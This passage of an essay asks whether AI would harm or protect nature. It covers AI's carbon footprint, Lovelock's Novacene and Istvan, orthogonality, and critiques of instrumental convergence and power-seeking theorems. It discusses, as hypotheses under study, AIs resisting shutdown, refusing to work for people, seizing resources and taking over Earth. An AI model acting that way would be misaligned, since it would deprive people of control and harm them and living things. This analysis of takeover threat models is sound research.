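That is as much as an office worker causes in 13 days. A clerk would have to process nearly 7,800 invoices a day to match the AI's impact per invoice. On these assumptions, the AI's impact is much smaller, as long as the employer gives up the clerk's desk and the clerk does not commute to another job. If the clerk stays to check the AI's output, there may be no saving.

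For programming, AI can be worse for the environment than humans. Hunner (2026), a programmer's blog, cites Simon Couch's estimate that his own heavy use of a coding agent takes about 1,300 Wh a day. That is more than twice the 600 Wh that a 75-watt laptop, the figure in the writing study, uses in an eight-hour day. The programmer normally keeps the laptop on, so the agent's electricity is additional. With Hunner's assumptions about American power, the agent emits about 710 grams of carbon dioxide a day, or a fifth of the 3.5 kilograms that *MADP* attributes to an office worker. To offset this, the agent would have to save more than a fifth of a working day's commuting and office use.

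Comparing whole footprints gives the opposite result for the same kind of work. orbitingfrog's *The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint* (2026) estimates that building a software project with AI takes about 100 kilowatt-hours, while three American developers working for three months would use about 3,300 kilowatt-hours at home. The post also includes the objection that people use this energy whether or not they are coding.

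Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that studies have found AI helps developers release more software, but that they also work longer hours. If so, emissions per program may fall, but the AI's emissions are added to the developers' own instead of replacing them.

### Energy that AI could save

AI can also help people use less energy in factories, buildings and power grids. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use worldwide. On these numbers, AI could save much more energy than it uses, since 13 exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The comparison is inexact because the savings include fuels as well as electricity and the dates are five years apart.

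However, the energy savings are less certain than data centres' energy use. AI could save the 13 exajoules if people overcame the barriers to using it more widely. Energy companies told the IEA that their largest barrier is a lack of digital skills. AI tools also need electricity data, but policies that open this data to others cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. Data centres, in contrast, are already running, and companies have committed money to many more.

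A fair estimate must also compare AI with what people would otherwise have used. Suppose AI cuts a cement factory's fuel use by 8%, and ordinary control software would have cut it by 5%. AI should get credit for only the additional three percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls for a stated comparison of this kind. It also argues that a useful application in one sector "does not grant a general environmental credit to all AI infrastructure". For example, the fuel a small program saves at the cement factory does not offset the impact of a video generator that would have run anyway.

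Economic growth from AI could cancel some of the savings. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, depending on how widely people adopt AI. This is about as large as the possible 3% saving. The effect on the climate would depend on where the energy came from, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI's boost to growth.

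### Conservation, oil and mining

Conservationists use AI mainly to find out what is happening to nature. It can sort photographs from automatic cameras in forests, pick out bird calls in recordings, and spot cleared land in satellite images. The computing can use very little energy. *CHMv2*, which describes a global map of forest canopy height made with AI, estimates that training the part of the system that predicts tree height used 2,772 kilowatt-hours and emitted 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that making the map emitted another 3 tonnes. The total is about a quarter of what one American emits in a year, but it excludes the training of DINOv3, the large image model the system is built on.

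A map of the world's forests protects trees only if someone acts on it, even though making it emitted only 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To show that the map reduced tree loss, researchers would have to compare places where rangers or officials used it with similar places where they did not. A logging company could also use the map to look for the tallest timber. Similarly, a program that recognises animals in camera images can be very good at telling a leopard from a deer and still make no difference to how many leopards survive.

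Oil companies use AI to decide where to drill and to interpret seismic surveys, which use echoes to reveal layers of rock underground. This could matter more for the climate than the electricity AI uses. The IEA projects that all data centres together will cause 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes, so AI would add as much carbon dioxide if it made oil cheap enough to raise consumption by about 2.2 million barrels a day, or about 2% of what the world burns now.

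AI adds less to total oil production than the amount of oil companies find with it, because some of that oil replaces oil from other wells and some would have been found anyway, only later or at greater cost. Estimates of the emissions AI avoids can also be too high, because people might have made some of those cuts without it. Counting all the cuts but leaving out the extra oil makes AI look better for the climate than it is.

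Using AI in mining can help the climate but harm wildlife. A company that uses AI to find copper may supply material for wind turbines and electric cars, which reduce emissions, but it may also open a mine in a forest that nobody had a reason to clear before. Better predictions could also let the company drill fewer test holes or choose a deposit under land that is already damaged. Whether it does either depends on the price of copper and where the law allows mining.

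## The case that AI would look after nature

So far, people have decided what AI is used for, such as finding poachers or copper deposits. The hope that AI would look after nature concerns AIs that make these decisions themselves, either in an AI-run economy or after people are gone. Some people think such AIs would need a healthy planet to survive. Others think a wiser mind would recognize nature's value, or that machines would need less land than people do.

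### Lovelock's argument from self-interest

The British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) is best known for Gaia theory, the idea that living things, air, rocks and oceans act together to keep Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that today's AI would give rise to electronic beings that design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, by which he meant beings made of engineered materials rather than people with machine parts. According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, they will think 10,000 times faster than people but depend just as much on the health of the planet.

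His argument runs as follows:

1. Electronic beings could not survive on an overheated Earth.
2. Living things keep Earth cool.
3. Electronic beings will therefore protect living things.

The conclusion follows only if the machines have no cheaper way to keep Earth cool.

Lovelock put the temperature limit for both people and machines at about 50°C, according to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019). That limit is too low for electronics. Processors in ordinary servers often run at 60 to 90°C, and carmakers use some chips rated for 125°C. Hot air does make cooling harder, because a chip sheds heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. A chip at 80°C is 65 degrees hotter than air at 15°C but only 30 degrees hotter than air at 50°C, so it would need roughly twice as much airflow in the hotter air, which machines could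 supply.

Lovelock had a better reason for the limit, based on the planet's climate. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, he argues that if Earth's average temperature reached 47°C, evaporating seawater would trap more heat and evaporate more water until Earth became like Venus, too hot even for silicon-based intelligence. Some climate models put the danger point much higher. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) cites simulations in which Earth starts losing its oceans to space at an average of about 77°C. The present average is about 15°C, and Lovelock himself thought 47°C very unlikely in the imaginable future. He was more worried that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the natural cooling system of an already warm planet.

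The claim that life cools Earth has more support. Tiny sea creatures build shells from dissolved carbon, and the shells pile up as chalk and limestone, which keeps the carbon out of the air. On land, rainwater containing carbon dioxide slowly dissolves silicate rocks, and rivers wash the carbon into the sea. Plants make this process, called weathering, roughly 2 to 10 times as fast, according to experiments cited in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024).

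The claim that life regulates the climate, as well as cooling it, is more controversial. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson published Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with dark and pale daisies. As the planet's sun brightens, pale daisies spread, reflect more light and hold the temperature steady. Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* reports that the model won over some scientists, while others still do not believe the theory. Daisyworld shows that living things could regulate a planet's temperature without planning to, but not that they do so on Earth.

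Some of the cooling would continue without life. Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that calcium carbonate would still settle on the sea floor once enough had built up in the water. They also say that the cycle takes about half a million years to regulate carbon dioxide, so an AI that got rid of all plants would take a very long time to lose much of this cooling. Burning the forests or letting them rot would cause a more immediate problem, because their carbon would enter the air within decades.

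### Cooling Earth without living things

The main objection to Lovelock's argument is that the machines would not need forests if they could keep the planet cool enough by reflecting sunlight with mirrors. Lovelock suggested the mirrors himself in *James Lovelock*, a 2019 BBC Science Focus interview, where he also said the machines would be "obliged" to help keep the planet cool.

The mirrors would have to block a surprisingly small part of the sunlight. In the figures Haqq-Misra and Wolf use, the Sun will be 9.1% brighter in a billion years. To bring sunlight back to its present level, a shade would have to block:

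1 − 1 ÷ 1.091 = 0.083, or about 8%

Building it would be a vast project, but Lovelock was imagining beings far more capable than people. The science writer Tom Chivers raised a similar objection in his UnHerd review of the book, asking why such powerful AIs would keep Earth recognisable when they could remove its atmosphere or turn the whole planet into processors.

A need for cooling doesn't protect all of nature, either. A plantation of a single fast-growing tree species might remove as much carbon dioxide as a wild forest with hundreds of species. By the measures in the first section, Lovelock's machines would have a reason to maintain one ecosystem function, but little reason to preserve the number of species or leave living things free from control.

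A defender of Lovelock could reply that living things repair and replace themselves without the machines' help, while mirrors need constant maintenance. A cautious AI might keep forests as a backup. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* says that he expected the machines both to conserve life and to cool the planet by engineering. But an AI would keep a forest as a backup only while that was more useful to it than other uses of the land. Self-interest may not protect nature permanently, because artificial systems might one day do what ecosystems do now, as The Conversation's *Is an ethic of biodiversity enough* points out about people.

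The machines could also leave Earth. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that nowhere else in the Solar System would be better. That is true for people, but less clear for machines, which Powell reports would need neither oxygen nor water. A solar-powered computer in space never has to run through the night. If the machines left, they would lose their reason to protect Earth's life, but they would also stop competing with it for land.

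Lovelock did not claim that AI would protect nature forever. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), another extract from the book, he wrote that the new beings would need the organic world "initially at least". According to Powell, he thought they might later replace plants with solar-powered equivalents and trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then plummet and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote. He was optimistic because he cared about the survival of intelligence, which he expected the machines to carry on, but a reader who cares about wildlife and forests has much less reason to be optimistic.

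### Istvan's biodiverse planet

In Merion West, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan argues that an AI as intelligent as people would, like any intelligent person, prefer a stable planet with many species and renewable resources to an ecological wasteland. He says it might decide that people are bad stewards and respond by finding technical fixes for the damage, refusing to work for them, or even turning against them.

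The argument is weakest where it compares AI with a person. People want clean rivers and healthy soil because they need to drink and eat, and many also enjoy wild places. A machine might use a river only for cooling and soil only to build on. It could also get renewable energy from solar panels, which work just as well in places with no other species.

Istvan also leaves out the possibility that an AI could choose a planet covered with equipment it finds useful. Almost any agent would prefer a living planet to a useless wasteland, but to prove that an AI would protect nature out of self-interest, Istvan would have to show that a wild forest is worth more to it than a solar farm on the same land.

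One reason an AI might look after nature is to study the chemical and genetic designs that living things have evolved over billions of years. This could justify keeping samples of every species, as well as some living populations, since researchers cannot learn how a forest works from frozen seeds. It would be a weaker reason to preserve forests across whole continents.

### The brightening Sun

In the very long run, nature may need technology to survive. The Sun grows about 1% brighter every 100 million years, and most scientists expect it to make Earth uninhabitable eventually. In *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (2022), Jebari and Sandberg conclude that even people who value ecosystems above human interests have a strong reason to preserve industrial civilisation, because it could extend the life of the biosphere, perhaps by several billion years.

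The Sun could kill land plants in two ways. They could overheat, or they could run out of carbon dioxide. The second can happen because warmth speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. If volcanoes keep releasing the gas at today's rate, weathering must settle at the same rate, and the model that Graham and colleagues use then gives:

soil carbon dioxide ÷ present level = exp(−warming ÷ (T × β))

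Here T is the warming, in degrees, that would make weathering about 2.7 times faster if carbon dioxide stayed the same, and β measures how strongly weathering depends on carbon dioxide. In an older, widely used model, T = 13.7 and β = 0.25, so ten degrees of warming would cut soil carbon dioxide to about 5% of its present level. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) uses newer estimates, T = 31 and β = 0.41. With these, about 46% would remain, and plants would be much less likely to starve.

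This is why estimates of when land plants will die out have moved later. In 1982 Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated 100 million years from now, and many later studies settled on about a billion. Graham and colleagues estimate 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, with heat as the likely cause. The upper figure assumes that some plants can live at 65°C instead of the usual limit of 50°C. One grass that grows near hot springs can survive weeks of daily exposure to 65°C at its roots, with the help of a fungus that carries a virus.

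Two later studies partly support the longer estimates. Zhu and colleagues found that strong weathering on the sea floor could shorten the time by about 300 million years, and that very large swings in volcanic activity could cut it to less than a billion years. They still think more than a billion years is likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model and estimated 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. They did not settle how much carbon dioxide weathering would remove, or how little of it plants could live on.

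A capable civilisation could protect life from the Sun with sunshades, reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or, more ambitiously, by moving Earth further away. Haqq-Misra and Wolf add that evolution could help if plants came to tolerate more heat or less carbon dioxide. They also consider plants that spread into the upper atmosphere and then into space. Technology may therefore not be the only way to keep life going, though no species has yet protected itself from its star without it.

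But the argument does not favour AI over people. Jebari and Sandberg were writing about human civilisation, and although an AI might develop the technology sooner, humans have a billion years to do it. Whoever has the technology must also want to save the biosphere. When asked in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* whether his cyborgs could survive the warming Sun, Lovelock said they might not worry about it, because the time left would seem an eternity to such fast thinkers.

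If an AI destroyed the biosphere this century, life on Earth would lose more than a billion years that it would probably have had without any help. In *Humanity*, the Institute for Futures Studies' summary of the research, Jebari says that no known technology can destroy the whole biosphere, and that letting human civilisation continue is the least risky choice. Someone who agreed with him about the Sun could still oppose handing control to an AI whose plans for Earth were unknown.

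### Would a wiser mind value nature?

An AI might also protect nature because nature deserves protection, even if the AI had no use for it. People who expect this usually rely on four claims:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, a view called moral realism.
- One of these truths is that nature deserves protection.
- A superintelligence would discover it.
- Having discovered it, the AI would act on it.

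The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested something like the third claim. In a passage quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018), he writes that people understand right and wrong imperfectly and that a superintelligence "could understand these things better".

But Bostrom also argues that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes his description of intelligence and final goals as "independent variables". On this view, an AI could know more about ecology than any human ecologist and use that knowledge only to clear forests faster.

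The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. When something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it judges both goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. It predicts that switching to conservation would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its old goal. Although it reflected on its goals without making a mistake, this did not make the ecosystems any safer.

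The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that an AI that did so must have had a different goal from the start, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He also describes one way the original paperclip maker could change. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find, but promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the conservation goal. The paperclip maker agrees because this results in more paperclips, so it ends up protecting nature through a bargain rather than by becoming wiser.

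The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this relies on too narrow an idea of intelligence. They think a superintelligence would also be better than people at ethical reasoning. If an AI could work out how to rob a bank to help it win a board game, they ask, why couldn't it work out that killing everyone is bad?

Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim does not mean accepting it. A more intelligent person is less likely to believe the false claim that the moon is made of green cheese. To an AI that cares only about winning board games, "bad" means winning fewer of them, and killing everyone may not be bad in that sense.

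A moral realist will say that this reply assumes what it is meant to prove. If it is true that destroying a particular forest is wrong, whatever the AI's goals, then an AI that is very good at finding truths should find this one too. *Against Coercion* (2026), which defends this view, argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will agree about values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then do what was right whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström himself accepts that moral realism leaves some questions unsettled, though he still thinks the danger from superintelligence is worth taking seriously.

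The AI might not act on what it knew. Smokers often carry on even though they know they have good reason to stop. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motive to avoid it, while others think a person could make the judgement and have no such motive. If the second group is right, an AI might know that clearing forests is wrong and clear them anyway.

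It is also uncertain what the AI would discover about nature. Istvan mentions the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has suggested that people might reduce animal suffering by letting predators die out or by genetically altering them so that they no longer eat meat. A superintelligence that reached the same conclusion might remove every wolf from the wild or turn wolves into grazers. Many conservationists would see that as a disaster, even if the AI understood morality perfectly and was acting for the good of animals.

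The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often they would occur, so it gives neither side much evidence about what is likely. A superintelligence devoted to coral reefs is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. *Against Coercion* also considers an AI that takes on people's evolved moral values. Such an AI might learn to care about whales, or its makers might train it to protect nature, but it could just as well pick up people's taste for cheap beef and large houses.

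### The land a machine needs

The most concrete reason for hope is that machines don't eat, so an AI that replaced people would not need farmland, the largest human use of land. The saving is easy to estimate. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland and about 8 billion people:

48 million km² ÷ 8 billion people = 6,000 m², or 0.6 hectares per person

A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night and all seasons, and a powerful AI processor uses about 1 kilowatt:

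6,000 m² × 10 watts = 60,000 watts

60,000 ÷ 1,000 = 60 processors

On these figures, the land that feeds one person could power 60 processors, mostly because farming turns so little sunlight into food. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy, so the 6,000 square metres of farmland that feed one person supply only 0.017 watts per square metre, about 1/600 as much as a solar farm.

Each input could be different. Ten watts per square metre is slightly less than the earlier figure for a solar farm in a sunny place, and a cloudy country might get half as much. About two-thirds of farmland is pasture, much of it too dry or steep for crops. Cooling and other overheads also need power, and in the invoice study they raised power use by about half.

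| Assumption | Processors per person's farmland |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 |
| Cooling and other overheads add half | 40 |
| Solar farms produce 5 watts per m² | 30 |
| Cropland only, 0.2 hectares per person | 20 |
| All three changes together | about 7 |

However, nobody knows how many processors a mind as capable as a person's would need. If it needed eight, the original 60 processors would support seven minds, and under the table's most cautious assumptions, one person's cropland would support not quite one mind. But better hardware could reduce the electricity each mind needed, and nuclear power would take much less land than solar.

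Still, AI could need far less land than people do. If 8 billion machine minds replaced 8 billion people, and each ran on one processor with no overheads, their solar farms would cover 800,000 square kilometres. That is about 0.6% of the world's land, while farmland now takes up about 36%. Many of the panels could also go in deserts, where they would displace little plant growth, though deserts too have species that live nowhere else.

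These figures leave out mines, factories and anything else the machines might build. They also depend on people being gone and on the machines leaving the old farms alone, unlike many landowners in the parts of Japan that are losing people.

The number of minds can also change. At 100 square metres each, 480 billion processors, or 60 for each person alive today, would need as much land as all the world's farms. One person can eat only so much, so demand for farmland depends heavily on how many people there are, and raising another generation takes decades. An AI can copy itself as soon as there is a processor to run the copy, and the number of processors could grow very quickly once machines build them. For many goals, more computing would always be of some use, so an AI might still have a use for all the land there is, even if each processor needed only 100 square metres.

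## The argument that AI would take the resources life depends on

If an AI had a use for all the land there is, it would compete for it with forests and wild animals. This is the central worry in AISafety.info's *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* (2024), a short article by a team of specialists and volunteers who write about AI risk. Their answer to the question is no. The reasoning has six steps, which the article does not number:

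1. A misaligned superintelligence would have some goal, and more resources would help it reach almost any goal.
2. Sunlight, land and atoms are such resources.
3. Living things need them too.
4. The AI could take them faster than living things could hold on to them.
5. Nothing in the AI's goals would stop it.
6. Living things would therefore lose most or all of what they need.

The fifth step is mostly implicit. In a footnote, the team allows that nature might survive if the AI happened to value it for its own sake, but does not expect this.

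The article contrasts AI with nuclear war, after which the sunlight that used to fall on wheat fields would fall on weeds and, in time, on trees. After an AI takeover, the AI would still be there to use that sunlight. AISafety.info compares this to the way humans have hunted or outcompeted many other species, except that this time the AI would outpace people and the rest of life.

The argument assumes that the AI has already killed everyone, but whether it would then destroy nature depends partly on why it killed them. An AI that wanted people's farms and cities would probably want the forests as well, but one that killed people because they might switch it off or build a rival would have no such reason to destroy forests. Human extinction alone would therefore not show that the AI would go on to destroy nature. The argument also needs a reason to think that the AI would want more and more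 resources.

### Why different goals can require the same means

The argument usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Its best-known advocates are the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", and Nick Bostrom, in a 2012 paper. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of making paperclips will both fail if someone switches them off early, and both could do more with more electricity. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom expected many AIs to seek greater intelligence and to prevent changes to their own goals.

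An AI can do far more damage in pursuing a goal than the goal itself would suggest. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might turn the whole planet into computers to work on it. That would destroy the forests, even though the goal has nothing to do with them.

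The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments like this run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- Goal Realization: some means, such as power or money, would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

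Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can choose not to pursue something useful to it, or pursue it only in moderation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their rivals.

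Thorstad is writing about human control, but an argument about nature needs an equally strong claim. It must show that AI would take so much land or energy that ecosystems could not survive on what was left. Bostrom's wording is more modest. In the discussion of *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one participant points out that Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals, and that going from there to the "vast majority" is a huge leap.

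### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether power-seeking follows from the situations agents are in, or whether people expect it only because they imagine AI as human. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. It consists of a finite set of situations, called states, and actions that lead from one state to another. Each state gives a reward, and the agent follows whichever plan earns the most. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The power of a state s is then:

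power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. The average is over the reward functions, or goals, that the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, where the average reward is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either picks the better one. The higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

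The theorems also show that keeping options open is the best plan for "most" goals, meaning most of the ways a set of rewards can be assigned to outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, in state A or in state B, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned one to each. Shutdown gets the top reward in only two of the six possible assignments, so staying on is better in the other four. With 99 other final states instead of two, staying on would be better in 99% of assignments.

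This doesn't show that a real AI would clear forests. The results apply to agents that choose perfectly in a finite model, while real AIs rarely choose perfectly and seldom see everything that matters. Turner and colleagues proved nothing about collecting resources and only conjecture that agents who care enough about the future would tend to do so at others' expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to give an AI a good goal, so the possible goals are not equally likely.

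One of their examples gives some support to conservation. They suggest that in a room with a vase, the best plan for most goals is to leave the vase intact at first, because breaking it would remove options. Similarly, an AI could clear a standing forest later, but it might never be able to rebuild one it had cleared. However, this is a reason to wait only if the AI might want the forest, and waiting also means not using the land in the meantime.

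Thorstad objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it is the best plan for most goals. Designers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then counting states was also a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in the original case.

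Thorstad also doubts that the number of harmful options is good evidence of how likely an agent is to choose one. There are many ways to harm an old lady trying to cross the street and only a few ways to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to rob her. The likelihood depends on how the person came to have their values, or how the AI was trained. He adds that the theorems are equally compatible with an AI that seeks power to save the whales.

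### A weaker claim about power

Some of the argument survives these criticisms. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent with randomly chosen goals. If one position lets the agent do everything it could do in another, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. But in real choices an agent usually has to give up some abilities to gain others, and then there may be no general answer to which position has more power.

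A simple case with four possible outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. The table gives the value each agent can expect, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

| Agent | Position A | Position B |
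|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers A, because it can avoid the one thing it dislikes, while the other agent prefers B. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any agent would be tempted to try unless it was already content or would have to give up too much in the attempt. This applies to a superintelligence that could take control of the Earth, but it is less useful for predicting what the AI would do once in control. The AI could turn the Amazon into a solar farm, but whether it did would depend on its final goals.

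More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Land is harder to share, because although grass can grow under solar panels, a mature forest cannot.

Other philosophers have found further gaps. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, concludes that even agents with random desires would lean towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance. That could be bad for wild places, where fires, floods and diseases are hard to predict, but this tendency does not guarantee a takeover. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines two kinds of account, including one in which an act promotes a goal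 if it makes success more probable, and argues that neither supports the dangerous conclusion.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If this is right, an AI that wanted only paperclips need not resist becoming a conservationist, nor need an AI that started out caring about nature resist the opposite change.

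These criticisms leave the danger to nature unproven, but it could still be large. Training might give an AI goals that lead it to want a great deal of land, even if most possible goals would not.

### Consumption and side effects

People who expect AI to destroy nature describe two ways it could happen. One is direct consumption, in which the AI takes the land, light or materials that living things use. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online resources for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this the most likely outcome of a rush to build AI smarter than people. In this scenario the AI "consumes the Earth for resources" and wipes out humanity in the process.

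AI could also do damage as a side effect. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very intelligent machines might rearrange the world for strange purposes, "and we die as a side effect". AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* gives examples of both consumption and side effects. The AI might consume resources by capturing all of the Sun's energy or taking planets apart for raw materials. It might also cover the Earth with power plants and factories whose waste heat scorches whatever is left.

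Side effects are dangerous even if AI and nature do not compete for anything. An AI that builds only in the Sahara could still kill the Congo rainforest if its factories release enough heat or toxic gas. Air and ocean currents can carry pollution almost everywhere, so it can do damage far beyond the habitat that the buildings themselves destroy.

People have a selfish reason to limit this kind of damage, because they breathe the same air as other animals. Machines do not breathe, and the air could become too hot for most plants before it was too hot for processors. The machines might find it easier to add cooling fans than to cut back industry.

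An AI could also change the environment on purpose. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so dry air without oxygen might suit machines better. AISafety.info suggests that an AI might cool its surroundings close to absolute zero to compute efficiently. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. Cooling a computer from 288 K, the Earth's present average temperature, to 29 K would cut this minimum to about a tenth. Nothing could grow on a planet that cold (−244°C), but today's chips use far more energy than the minimum, and an AI could put its cold computers in space instead of cooling a planet.

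What could save a forest depends on whether an AI would use its land or only pollute it. If the AI had a use for the land, it would have to give up something valuable to leave the forest alone. If the forest was only in the path of its pollution, a filter or a different site might be enough. An AI completely indifferent to nature would neither spare the land nor protect the forest from pollution unless doing so also benefited the AI.

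### Goals that need less than a planet

Many goals can be met without much land. An AI whose goal is to keep one hospital running for a century needs electricity, spare parts and medicine, but has no obvious use for the Amazon rainforest.

The usual reply is that extra resources could still make success a little more certain. The hospital might burn down, so the AI builds a second one, and then guards both. Whether it goes on depends on:

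extra chance of success × value of success > cost of taking more

Suppose the AI is already 99.99% sure of achieving its goal. Taking the Amazon could raise that by at most 0.01 percentage points, a gain worth one ten-thousandth of the goal's value. The AI would clear the forest only if it expected to lose less than that by doing so, and the equipment used up or a slight preference for leaving forests alone could outweigh the gain. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing in the AI's goals would stop it.

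There could also be many AIs, and a single one with unlimited ambitions might be enough. If each of 50 AIs had a 5% chance of such ambitions, the chance that at least one had them would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92, or 92%

This treats the 50 AIs as independent. AIs with similar training would probably have similar goals, which would make it more likely that all were safe or that many were dangerous. The other 49 might also stop the one that tried to take everything.

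An AI can also have goals about how it gets a result. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, argues that most possible goals involve process, because there are far more ways to care about both process and outcomes than about outcomes alone. He expects people to try to give AI such goals, and thinks that if they make mistakes, the AI will probably have the wrong preferences about process rather than none.

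Cotton-Barratt considers an evolutionary reply, that the AIs that end up with the most power will tend to be the ones that sought it. He says this could fail if other agents punish AIs that try to seize power, or if a single AI is already in charge and has no competitors to put pressure on its goals. He also accepts that many rules about process would not prevent an AI from seeking power.

The content of an AI's rules matters most for nature. An AI that refused to lie or break a contract might still clear a rainforest. A rule against killing wild animals would protect much more, but the AI's makers would have to think of including it, and the AI would have to learn it correctly.

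### Rock, metal and dark galaxies

AISafety.info goes beyond the loss of forests and predicts that there would probably be no Earth at all. Planets are an inefficient use of matter, the team argues, because most of their material lies buried. They write that each square metre of usable surface has millions of tons of magma and other materials locked up beneath it. This is about right if it includes everything down to the centre of the planet:

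6 × 10²¹ tonnes ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = about 12 million tonnes per m²

However, more than 90% of the Earth's mass is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. An AI might run short of rarer elements long before it had used most of the rock. Life has had billions of years to spread and still uses only a tiny part of the planet's carbon.

Taking the planet apart would also require about 2.5 × 10³² joules to lift all of its material away against its own gravity. The sunlight that now reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, would take around 47 million years to supply that much energy. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and could collect it in about eight days.

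Even if an AI left nearly all of the Earth's rock in place, the planet could still lose its forests and nearly all of its wildlife. An AI can make solar panels largely from silicon, glass and steel, which need nothing from deep underground, so it would mine near the surface, where most familiar life is. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors that left no light for the Earth, plants would die before it had dismantled any of the planet.

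An AI would have much less reason to clear a forest for the atoms in its wood than for the land and sunlight the forest uses. All living things together hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, while rocks hold roughly 100,000 times as much.

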